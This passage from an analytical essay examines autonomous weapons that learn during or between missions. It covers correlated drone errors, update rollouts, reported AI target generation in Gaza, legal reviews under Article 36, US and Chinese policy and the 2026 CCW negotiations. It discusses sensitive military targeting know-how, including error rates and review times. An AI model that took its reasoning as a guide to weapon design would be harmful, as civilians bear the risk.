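where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k drones out of 100. Adding the terms from k = 10 upwards gives about 0.00000008, so ten or more errors would occur less than once in ten million operations.

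Now suppose all the drones carry the same model and view the same scene from nearly the same angle. Either they all recognise the green bus and its passengers or they all fail to. There is a 99% chance that no drone errs and a 1% chance that all 100 do, so the average is still one error per operation.

Real fleets would probably fall in between, because the drones arrive at different times and see the road from different sides. The middle column of the table assumes that 2% of scenes are confusing and that each drone has a 50% chance of error in those scenes.

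| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no wrong attack | 37% | 98% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more | under 1 in 10 million | 2% | 1% |
| Typical number in a bad operation | 1 to 3 | about 50 | 100 |

If each wrong attack kills three people, all three fleets kill an average of three people per operation. But ten wrong attacks in one operation kill 30, which is a mass-casualty event by the definition used here. This is almost impossible if errors are independent, but quite possible if they are shared.

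The correlation between the drones' errors, ρ, accounts for the difference in spread. The variance of the number of wrong attacks is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

with n drones and an error chance of p. With ρ = 0, the standard deviation is about 1. With ρ = 0.1, it is already 3.3, and with ρ = 1, it is almost 10. A small correlation matters because it applies to every pair of drones, and 100 drones make 4,950 pairs.

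The shared fleet also gives less warning. Over 50 operations, the independent fleet would make about 50 wrong attacks, spread out enough for people to notice and investigate. The fully shared fleet would have a 60% chance of making none. In that case its commander would have a perfect record, even though the two fleets were equally dangerous on average.

Engineers call this kind of fault a common-mode failure. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where in 2011 a tsunami over 40 feet high topped the 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. More generators in the same low place would have added very little safety. Similarly, if a hundred drones use the same model, their judgements of the bus are not independent.

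### Three hours before anyone notices

The previous calculation covers a single scene, but a fault can also cause harm over time as the drones meet new scenes. If a fleet makes 20 attacks an hour and people notice a fault after three hours, up to 60 attacks could be wrong. If the fault affected only one attack in ten, such as those on vehicles with roof luggage, about six would be wrong.

In those three hours, someone has to discover a burnt bus and report it, an officer has to connect it with the software rather than with bad luck, and an order has to reach every crew. Drones already in the air may continue after the order. Scharre notes that it might not be possible to recall a Harpy after launch. If the fleet's drones search for an average of 75 minutes before attacking, 25 of them are in the air at any moment (20 per hour × 1.25 hours). If nobody can recall them, the total rises from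 60 engagements to 85.

Stopping the fleet is much faster than correcting it. The US Navy's mine-hunting project takes about six days to retrain a model. A fleet that kept flying ten hours a day during that time would make another 1,200 engagements with the old version. Civilians therefore remain at risk from the error until commanders ground the drones, and quick retraining helps only if commanders wait for the new version before flying again.

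*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes a precedent for finding a problem through statistics. Every month, CNA's analysts checked data on coalition operations in Afghanistan and divided the number of strikes that harmed civilians by the total number of strikes. This rate distinguishes greater danger per strike from an increase in the number of strikes. In January 2011 they saw the rate rising for several kinds of operation and alerted the coalition's headquarters, which changed its procedures. Both the rate and the number of casualties then fell again.

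A monthly check would be too slow for the fleet in the example, which could carry out 6,000 engagements in 30 days of flying. An hourly check would be fast enough in theory, but it would need hourly reports from the ground.

### One update for every drone

If a drone learned alone, the lesson it drew from a strike, right or wrong, would affect only its own later attacks. A shared update changes all 100 drones, so a correction to the bus's score protects people from all of them, while a false confirmation endangers people near any of them.

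Federated learning, the method Scaleout advertises, averages the drones' changes to the shared parameters. With equal weights, a change from one drone out of 100 moves those parameters by only a hundredth of its size. Averaging therefore protects fairly well against one drone's odd experience, but not against an error that most of the drones share. If 80 of the 100 drones have recorded a burning bus as a successful strike and made the same change, four fifths of that change remains in the average.

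Armed forces can also spread a bad lesson without any software. Lewis and Ilachinski recount that forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots at checkpoints after a few harmed civilians. This removed one of the few ways to warn drivers who had not noticed the soldiers. Later analysis found that the change led to more civilian harm overall. The reports of harm from warning shots were true, but they did not include the drivers whom a warning shot had saved.

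One safeguard is to give a new version to a few drones first. Suppose the old version errs in 10% of engagements. The new version either fixes the fault completely or errs in every engagement, and people need three hours to find out which. The fleet makes 60 engagements in that time.

| Choice | Wrong attacks if the update is good | Wrong attacks if it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 drones get it at once | 0 | 60 |
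| Five drones get it first | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| The fleet waits on the ground | 0 | 0 |

Updating every drone at once leads to fewer expected wrong attacks than the gradual release if the chance of a bad update is below 10%, and more if it is above 10%. If commanders ground the drones while engineers test the update, the update harms no civilians, but the force has no drones to use in the meantime. Commanders under attack might reasonably decide to keep flying them, which is one reason a fault might stay in use after people have found it.

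### Accidents that follow from ordinary faults

The formulas assume that people could identify and count each fault. Scharre draws on a less optimistic theory by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are inevitable, over a long enough time, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before people can react.

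The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that showed its position. Pressure rose and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators discovered the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and twenty minutes. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost about $1 billion.

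Each of these faults was ordinary. In a drone fleet, the equivalent could be a new model that gives roof luggage a threat score that is slightly too high, a jammed communications link and a market day. Testers might check each of these separately but never together. Scharre's remedy is to build slack into the system. A pause for human approval gives a person time to notice an odd combination that no engineer had listed.

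Other researchers have studied high-reliability organisations, which operate dangerous technology with very few accidents. Their members are thoroughly trained, constantly expect failure, and investigate near misses as well as accidents. The US Navy's submarine force is a strong example. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. After losing the Thresher in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a safety programme that controls design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

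At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years. Submarines changed in other ways too, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but the drop is too large to be luck. It is good evidence that careful organisations can make a complex weapon much safer. A weakness of Perrow's theory is that it is hard to refute with such a record, because a system without an accident so far might still have one later. Its more useful claim is that if two systems are equally complex, the one with less time between failures should have more serious accidents.

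Scharre doubts that many countries could apply SUBSAFE's standards to all their autonomous weapons. Learning makes this harder, because inspectors would have to repeat their tests for every new version of a drone's model, whereas the boat that SUBSAFE certifies is the one that goes to sea. An enemy also tries to make a weapon fail, while everyone at a nuclear plant normally wants the plant to work.

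The 1% in the drone example is also much more certain than any real estimate would be. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. NASA lost Columbia fewer than 100 missions later. Even a correct estimate can make a weapon sound safer than it is. If testing shows that a weapon attacks the wrong object once in every 10,000 encounters, it will make about 200 wrong attacks in a campaign with two million encounters.

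### When both sides react at machine speed

An error can also cause many deaths through the enemy's response. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. According to US regulators, a program carried out one large sale unusually fast, and high-speed trading programs then reacted to it and to one another. Later research disputed parts of this account and pointed to several causes, including possible manipulation, but in all these analyses automated trading at least made the crash worse.

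Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price falls too fast. They halted trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Nobody has the authority to halt both sides of a war. Scharre therefore warns of a "flash war", in which autonomous systems respond to each other and escalate a conflict before leaders understand how it began.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) explored this danger in a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia, in which the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This supports Scharre's argument that the mechanism is possible, since experienced people can give machines the authority to respond and then get a result they didn't want. The wargame does not show how likely such escalation is, because its designers decided what the machines could do, the players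 knew that nobody would die, and it was a single run of one scenario that could end differently with other players.

Human caution can also interrupt such a chain. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported the launch of five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. It is unclear what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, so he may not have prevented a war. But his reason for doubting the warning was not in the system's data, so another copy of the same software could not have used it.

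### Lavender and the Gospel

The war in Gaza is a disputed test of the part of the model about volume. The Israeli military has used software there to help produce large numbers of targets. Two of its reported tools, the Gospel and Lavender, are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. The Gospel proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender marks people. The main allegations come from the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to Common Dreams, their reporter spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

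Common Dreams reports that the Gospel produces dozens of buildings and structures to attack in a day. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* repeats a claim that the system generates targets "almost automatically". Nover's *Israel’s lethal AI* gives reported figures for Lavender of 37,000 potential targets and a 10% error rate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) adds that human reviews were reportedly often a "rubber stamp" as short as 20 seconds. Fortune (2024) reports that the Israeli military had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

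The Israeli military rejects much of this. In a reply to The Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said that it strikes only military targets and operatives and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. In a statement reported by The Washington Times (2024), it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts who is one. It said its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. On 7 April 2024, a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender, according to UPI (2024).

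These accounts only partly conflict. A database that combines intelligence about people could also help officers decide whom to attack, whatever the army calls it. The army's rules could require an independent check even if some officers spent only 20 seconds on it. The army's denial that it uses AI to identify operatives is harder to reconcile with the reports. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but suggests that the evidence points to AI being used more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the military's digital tools and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

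If the reported figures are right, and the error rate means that 10% of the people on the list did not belong there, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The sources do not establish how many of those people the army attacked, or how many others died with them. The Conversation repeats a claim that a third system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to his family. If that is true, the system would have raised h, the number of deaths per wrong attack in the formula above, well beyond one.

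Review time matters just as much. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could go through all 37,000 in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the same list would take 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work. Software can produce names far faster than a small staff can check them, so approving each name limits the damage only if the staff grows or the list gets shorter.

The reports describe a large number of targets, a steady error rate that officers reportedly knew about, and a very short check. They don't describe a hundred weapons failing together, or an accident in Perrow's sense. This combination would cause many deaths more simply than a hidden fault would, and it requires neither an autonomous weapon nor a model that learns in combat.

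### The case that the risk is low

In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a study for CNA, Lewis (2018) argues that people worry about the wrong risks. He compares them to the oil company BP, which, three years before its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, required employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking. Lewis examines four common concerns: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are inherently unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them, and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. He concludes that the actual risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire from these concerns is low.

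Some of the concerns assume a general AI with its own intentions, which Lewis considered a distant prospect at best. A weapon also operates inside a larger process. Before anyone launches it, engineers test it, lawyers review it, commanders set rules of engagement and planners choose where to use it. If it cannot identify insurgents without uniforms, a commander can restrict it to missiles, which move very differently from airliners. Lewis also rejects perfection as a standard, because soldiers make mistakes too. He proposes that a machine should pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier would.

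Evidence supports this argument. The new guidance that reduced civilian casualties in Afghanistan also left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure. Lewis and Ilachinski estimate that casualties fell by 20% within the first year. They base their later work on about 2,000 real incidents of civilian harm. About half of the incidents in Afghanistan began with a misidentification, which a more accurate missile would not have prevented.

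They propose using AI to warn the people who make the decisions. Software could alert an operator when someone walks into the target area, a building looks different from the picture planners used, a tracked vehicle has been confused with another, or a red cross is visible on a roof. The Australian military has tested recognition of protected symbols in field experiments. A false alarm delays an attack, which is a less serious error than a false target that can kill someone. But such a system can still do harm if operators come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that no civilians are present.

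An incident that Lewis and Ilachinski use to illustrate patience suggests that a separate check can work because it supplies different evidence. A helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. There was no urgent threat, so the crew flew to another position and saw from there that the two people were children.

The main obstacle is that armed forces have to want such tools. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they did not see militaries seeking capabilities to reduce civilian harm. Their case is therefore stronger on what software could do than on what armed forces will do with it.

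### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Scharre and Lewis disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Scharre does not assume a general AI, and a simultaneous failure of many identical weapons is not among the four concerns Lewis examines. Lewis also warns of operators who trust a system too much and of autonomous weapons with no person to override them. He notes that a system that evolves after testing may no longer be the one the testers approved, and he calls for new test methods.

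Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to reduce average deaths or prevent the worst case. Suppose 100 human crews each have a 2% chance of misjudging a scene, independently of one another, while 100 drones sharing one model have a 1% chance of all misjudging it together. The drones pass Lewis's test because they make one wrong attack per operation on average, and the crews make two. But the crews would make ten or more wrong attacks in only about one in 30,000 operations, while the drones would make 100 wrong attacks in one in 100. Someone who wants the fewest deaths overall would choose the drones, while someone who mainly wants to prevent mass casualties would choose the crews or divide the fleet among different models and places.

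The comparison favours the crews partly because it assumes their errors are independent. Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would make exactly the same mistake, but people who use the same outdated database can all approve the same wrong target, as the strike in Minab showed. Having many people make the decisions gives less protection as they rely more on shared software.

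The other main assumption is that development is slow. Lewis is confident partly because a slow process screens out problems. An American weapons programme took an average of 91 months from the first analysis of requirements to the first usable system, whereas retraining now takes days or hours in some projects. His argument still holds for those weapons if their tests and reviews still screen out problems. But if engineers have shortened these checks to fit the new cycle, they may not catch a fault before a single update spreads it to every drone.

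## Legal reviews and rules for weapons that change after approval

Lewis's argument that the risk is low relies partly on lawyers checking a weapon before anyone launches it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this legal review. A state that has joined the protocol and studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

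Lawyers approve a weapon based on how it behaved in tests. Suppose a drone attacks any vehicle that it scores at 0.80 or above, and it scored a minibus at 0.75 in the tests. If the drone then learns in flight and the score rises to 0.81, it will attack the minibus, which it never did in testing. The weapon would still be approved, even though the approval relied on a test result that no longer holds.

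This safeguard is applied unevenly even to weapons that never change. Only a few countries are known to conduct reviews, and the treaty prescribes no procedure. It is also doubtful that the duty has become customary law, which would bind countries outside the treaty. The United States has not joined the treaty, although its review programme is older.

### What the reviewers would have to foresee

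Autonomy makes the review harder. Lawyers have traditionally examined the weapon and left the lawfulness of each attack to the commander. If software selects the targets, lawyers must also ask whether it can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one, and how sure it must be. The standards for people are phrases such as "reasonable belief" and "reasonable certainty", which nobody has converted into a confidence score. Even a high score would be weak evidence if the model were as overconfident as the US Air Force's experimental program of 2021.

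Reviewers of a weapon that learns during a mission would have to foresee everything it might learn, which is probably impossible unless its designers have restricted the learning very tightly. Many lawyers therefore favour further reviews after deployment. But Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, and a later review comes too late if a drone has already begun attacking civilian minibuses.

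The legal answer is that each review must cover how the weapon behaves now and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. In symbols,

B(t) ⊆ Aₖ for every time t from review k until review k + 1

where B(t) is the set of things the weapon might do at time t, and Aₖ is the set that review k approved.

To meet this condition, the designers have to limit how fast the weapon can change. The network produces a raw output, z, which is then converted to a score. The minibus's score of 0.75 corresponds to a z of 1.10, and the threshold of 0.80 corresponds to 1.39. If each update can raise z by at most 0.02, the minibus stays below the threshold for at least 14 updates. A drone that updates once a minute would therefore need another review after 14 minutes. A van that scored 0.79 could cross the threshold on the fourth update. Testers can do this calculation only for vehicles they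 have photographed.

Some learning might not need a new review. A gun that learns to aim ahead of a moving target still does the same job, only better. But if it learns to fire at targets closer to civilians than the reviewers assumed, the danger has changed, and lawyers should review it again even if it now destroys more tanks. By the same reasoning, a weapon is permitted to learn to recognise civilians more reliably, but not to loosen the limits that people set.

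Designers could build this asymmetry into the drone by keeping a frozen copy of the approved model on board and allowing an attack only if both the frozen and the learning model score the object at 0.80 or above. However badly the learning model learned, the drone could not attack anything in a given image that the approved version would not have attacked. The condition above would then hold without a limit on the number of updates, at least for the choice of targets. The drone might learn to ignore real tanks, which is a military problem but not the one Article 36 exists to prevent. Requiring both models to agree looks like the most promising way to reconcile learning in flight with a review on the ground, though it can't correct a mistake both models make.

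Without such a design, reviews would be very hard to carry out in practice. If 100 drones each learn from their own experience, reviewers have 100 different weapons to examine, and would have to reach them during a war. Researchers are working on software that reports its own changes so that reviewers know when a review is due. But a drone can't send that report if it has lost its communications link, and reviewers would have little left to examine if it has exploded.

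### Reviews that continue after deployment

Retraining between missions is easier to review because people decide when a new version goes into use. They must still decide which changes are large enough to need legal review. States that conduct reviews generally treat a weapon as new if a modification changes its behaviour in a way that matters legally.

Under this rule, small changes can add up to a large one without a review. Suppose each new version increases the share of civilian vehicles attacked by mistake by half a percentage point, which reviewers consider insignificant. After ten versions, the error rate has risen from 5% to 10% without a review. With a new version every six days, that takes two months. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that lawyers approved instead of the previous version.

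In a proposal published by the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik recommends that armed forces review a system again as they gain experience with it, and that they monitor and respond to incidents during operations. He presents this as best practice, not a binding duty, and assumes that the force acts in good faith and has already tested and reviewed the system properly.

Besides the drones that misread a clothing pattern, he imagines officers who use a large language model to analyse targets. Under pressure, they phrase their requests urgently, which leads the model to favour speed over accuracy. A month later, a non-governmental organisation reveals that many of the approved targets were civilians. A model with fixed parameters could behave this way, so a change in users' behaviour can make a review out of date even if the software stays the same.

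The proposal's value depends on whether somebody notices the errors and reports them. Suppose five platoons each make one wrong strike, and each has a 20% chance of recognising its error. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The other platoons benefit from that discovery if headquarters warns them, and otherwise continue as before.

Reports are also more useful when the model stays the same, because a fault found last month is still there to investigate. In a weapon that changes itself, the fault may have disappeared, become worse or begun to affect another kind of vehicle. Kwik considers a ban on learning after deployment a useful safeguard where feasible, but says it tends to treat uncertainty as a static problem. In practice, such a ban and fault reporting support each other, because reviewers can study a model that doesn't change between versions.

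### The argument against approval of every attack

Most proposals for keeping learning weapons lawful add human control. In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Georgetown Journal of International Law, 2020), Hua argues that more control can make matters worse. She starts from the duty in Article 57 of the Protocol to take "constant care" to spare civilians. This duty has no precise definition and depends on what is feasible, and Hua finds no clear rule in it that a person must approve each attack. The phrase "meaningful human control", which many campaigners use, comes from a 2013 report by a non-governmental organisation and has no agreed definition.

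She next argues that military staffs already receive more data than they can read, and that each stage of planning adds delay. A learning system could revise its assessment continuously as the situation changed. The officer who had to approve its choice would have less information than the system and little time, and might not understand why it made that choice. In that case, the officer's approval would add delay and the appearance of control without protecting civilians.

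Hua therefore wants lawyers to reconsider any blanket rule that a person must approve every attack or be able to override the weapon at any time. She starts from a standard proposed by another lawyer, Alan Schuller, under which the weapon's compliance with the law must be reasonably predictable. She goes further than Schuller by asking designers to program the weapon to comply as fully as possible, for example by minimising civilian harm.

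Some of the evidence supports Hua. The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data, and the planners who approved the strike on Minab added no independent check. But she concedes that such weapons would be hard to predict and understand, that it might be impossible to hold anyone criminally responsible for a failure, and that deep learning in targeting was at the time only an aid to human operators.

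The argument is weak where it assumes that experience makes the system better. Experience did improve AlphaGo Zero, the main example, but a weapon that learns from wrongly labelled strikes gets worse. A system also can't minimise civilian harm unless it can measure it.

Waiting for approval also slows every attack, whereas an override causes delay only when someone uses it. An override does need a communications link, which an enemy can jam or perhaps exploit. But the argument about delay applies mostly to approval and gives little reason to remove the operator's button. Hua's case is strongest for missile defence, where seconds count and the targets look nothing like buses. It is much weaker for a drone over a road, where waiting a minute may let only one truck escape.

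### The American directive

US policy falls between requiring human approval for every attack and Hua's standard. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify which levels are appropriate or require a person to approve each engagement.

Under the directive, testing and training must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and the operator. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or ask the operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its link can't ask, so it must end the engagement. The directive also calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

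After the initial operational tests, the weapon must be verified and tested again whenever it is changed, to make sure the change has not weakened critical safety features. Engineers must rerun earlier software tests, with automated tools where feasible. Large changes to the algorithms, targets or intended environment can also require new approval from senior officials.

This rule is workable for retraining between missions. Repeating old tests takes little time, although they will not reveal a fault in situations that nobody has tested. If officials take the rule literally, it nearly prohibits learning during a mission, because a drone that changes its parameters between two buses can't be tested before it reaches the second one. Officials could still allow such learning by approving a range of changes in advance, as in the condition B(t) ⊆ Aₖ.

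The directive is the department's own policy, not a treaty, so the department can rewrite it. A senior official can also waive the special approval in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders have little means of checking how strictly officials apply the directive, because officials have declined to say which weapons they have reviewed.

### China's five traits

China put both learning and the lack of an abort into a proposed ban. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists five traits of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

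- lethality: it carries enough explosive or other means to kill
- autonomy: no person intervenes or exercises control during the entire task
- impossibility for termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it
- indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond human expectations

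China suggested that states could prohibit weapons with all five traits, following the example of the protocol that bans blinding lasers. Because a weapon would need all five to be banned, the ban would cover only one of the 32 possible combinations of traits. It would not cover a weapon that learns without limit and attacks indiscriminately if an operator could switch it off, or an unstoppable weapon with a fixed model.

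The Zaporizhzhia drone shows how little the ban would change. It was lethal and apparently had no antenna through which anyone could have stopped it. But it had a list of targets, and there is no evidence that it learned, so it would lack at least one of the five traits, and probably two.

The fourth trait narrows the ban further. Existing law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so the proposal would mostly ban a small group of weapons that are unlawful anyway. The fifth depends on what people expected, and a manufacturer could always claim to have expected whatever its weapon learned. China recognised part of this problem when it encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. It also left room for more traits by describing its list as "not limited to" these five. But if a weapon had to have every trait on the list to be banned, each addition would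 narrow the ban.

China sets much stricter conditions for "acceptable" weapons. They must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. Taken literally, these conditions would exclude any drone that continues its attack after losing its link, including many with last-mile guidance. Even with a perfect link, a command comes too late if it is sent just before impact, within about two seconds in the earlier example.

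Many weapons fall between the two categories and are neither unacceptable nor acceptable. They include the Zaporizhzhia drone and a learning drone that can't be recalled but is designed to distinguish its targets. China's paper doesn't explain what states should do about these weapons. It calls for tiered regulation but lets each country choose its own measures, and recommends training, restraint in research and ethical norms. A ban on weapons with any one of the last three traits would have closed the gap, but it would also have covered weapons that the major powers, probably including China, want to keep.

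### The clause on real-time learning

The most direct attempt to regulate learning during a mission took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts worked on elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) listed measures states should take to keep human judgement and control. One was to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Another was to ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it had a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The draft also recommended a legal review of modifications that significantly change a weapon's expected effects or how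 it identifies, selects and engages targets.

The measures were only recommendations, because the draft said "should". The wording "and/or" meant that a drone without an antenna could comply if a timer disabled it after half an hour, even if nobody could call it back before then. The draft also did not define "mission parameters", so if an operator told a drone to attack military trucks and the drone learned to classify buses as trucks, a government could argue that the mission had not changed. The explicit mention of machine learning counts against that reading, but the clause would have been clearer if it had referred to the target profile or the recogniser itself.

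The group also had to settle which weapons the text would cover. Before the adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said he understood the text to cover weapons that choose objects by themselves within a category of targets, as distinct from a particular formation that the attack's planners have picked out, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. So a drone that searches for "military trucks" along a road is covered, while one that its crew sends after a specific convoy may not be, even if both carry the same learning software.

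Both measures were still in the draft in the summer. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph that contained them, which it summarised as ensuring that only a human could change the target and mission parameters and that the weapon could be deactivated. The International Committee of the Red Cross also asked states to keep the paragraph in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and warned against losing its detail.

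On 3 September, in den Bosch presented a revised draft. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of that session, he had removed a paragraph that some delegations rejected because the word "shall" sounded like treaty language. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum it could accept and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package.

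The clause on mission parameters was apparently still there the next day, a few hours before adoption. Türkiye said it understood the clause to permit autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters a human had authorised beforehand.

That evening, the group adopted its report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). At a preparatory meeting a week later, France said the report lacked several elements, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The clause on real-time learning therefore seems to have been dropped in the last hours of a three-year negotiation.

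This conclusion depends mainly on an unofficial transcript of France's statement, but other delegations' remarks are consistent with it. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The United States said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

It is less clear whether the deactivation clause, which required states to be able to switch the weapon off, survived. France did not list it among the missing elements, which suggests that it survived in some form. But Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, which had included the clause. In den Bosch said that the report does specify how people exercise control.

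The July draft had also required that the weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost of an article by the German technology site heise online, reports that predictability, reliability and traceability were missing from the September text. The remaining requirement, in den Bosch said, was that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects.

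A general rule might still cover a weapon that learns during its mission. The December draft prohibited using a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires, and the ICRC considered this prohibition essential. If a drone may learn to attack buses, its effects are hard to anticipate. But each government would decide for itself whether the effects were too hard to anticipate, and a government that had just bought the drones would have a reason to decide they weren't. The lost clause would have been simpler to apply, since an engineer can compare the model before and after a flight to see whether it has changed.

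### Two more years

The agreed elements went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

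The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reported that states at the previous review conference had agreed only to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" over ten days of meetings. The new mandate is some progress, since it has an instrument as its goal, a text to start from and an end date. As in 2021, however, states have not committed to negotiating binding law.

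Support for such law is broad, although the numbers measure different things. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, including 66 parties to the convention. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The ICRC refers to 163 states that called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October. At least 35 of those 163 must be outside the convention, which has 128 parties.

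Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed negotiations on a treaty. Under the consensus rule, a single objection was enough to block the negotiations. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument but would accept a mix of binding and non-binding parts. Germany told heise online that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol, though it did not rule out another mandate that everyone could accept.

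Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Under this approach, the state using a learning weapon would decide what learning is acceptable. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction at the conference.

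The United States also opposed binding rules, according to Khaama Press, and heise online reports that it wanted five years for the next phase instead of two. Its public statements were more constructive than Russia's. In September it praised the agreed text, said the review of modified weapons still needed work, and proposed expert subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law. Such exchanges could help countries that have never reviewed a learning weapon, but they would not require any country to stop using one.

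The ICRC regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. In its August paper, it proposed that the weapons still permitted should target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A bus that soldiers have borrowed can be a lawful target until they return it, when it becomes a civilian vehicle again, but a weapon that selected it earlier may not detect the change. Under this restriction, no lawful target profile could include buses. A recogniser that mistakes a bus for a truck could still hit one, so the restriction would work best together with the lost limit on learning.

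States that want that limit back can try to restore it in the new group of experts, but the governments that wanted it removed can block it again there. Supporters of the limit could instead negotiate a separate treaty, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could prohibit learning during a mission outright, but Russia and the United States would probably not join. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned in September that spreading the talks over several forums could deepen the divisions between states.
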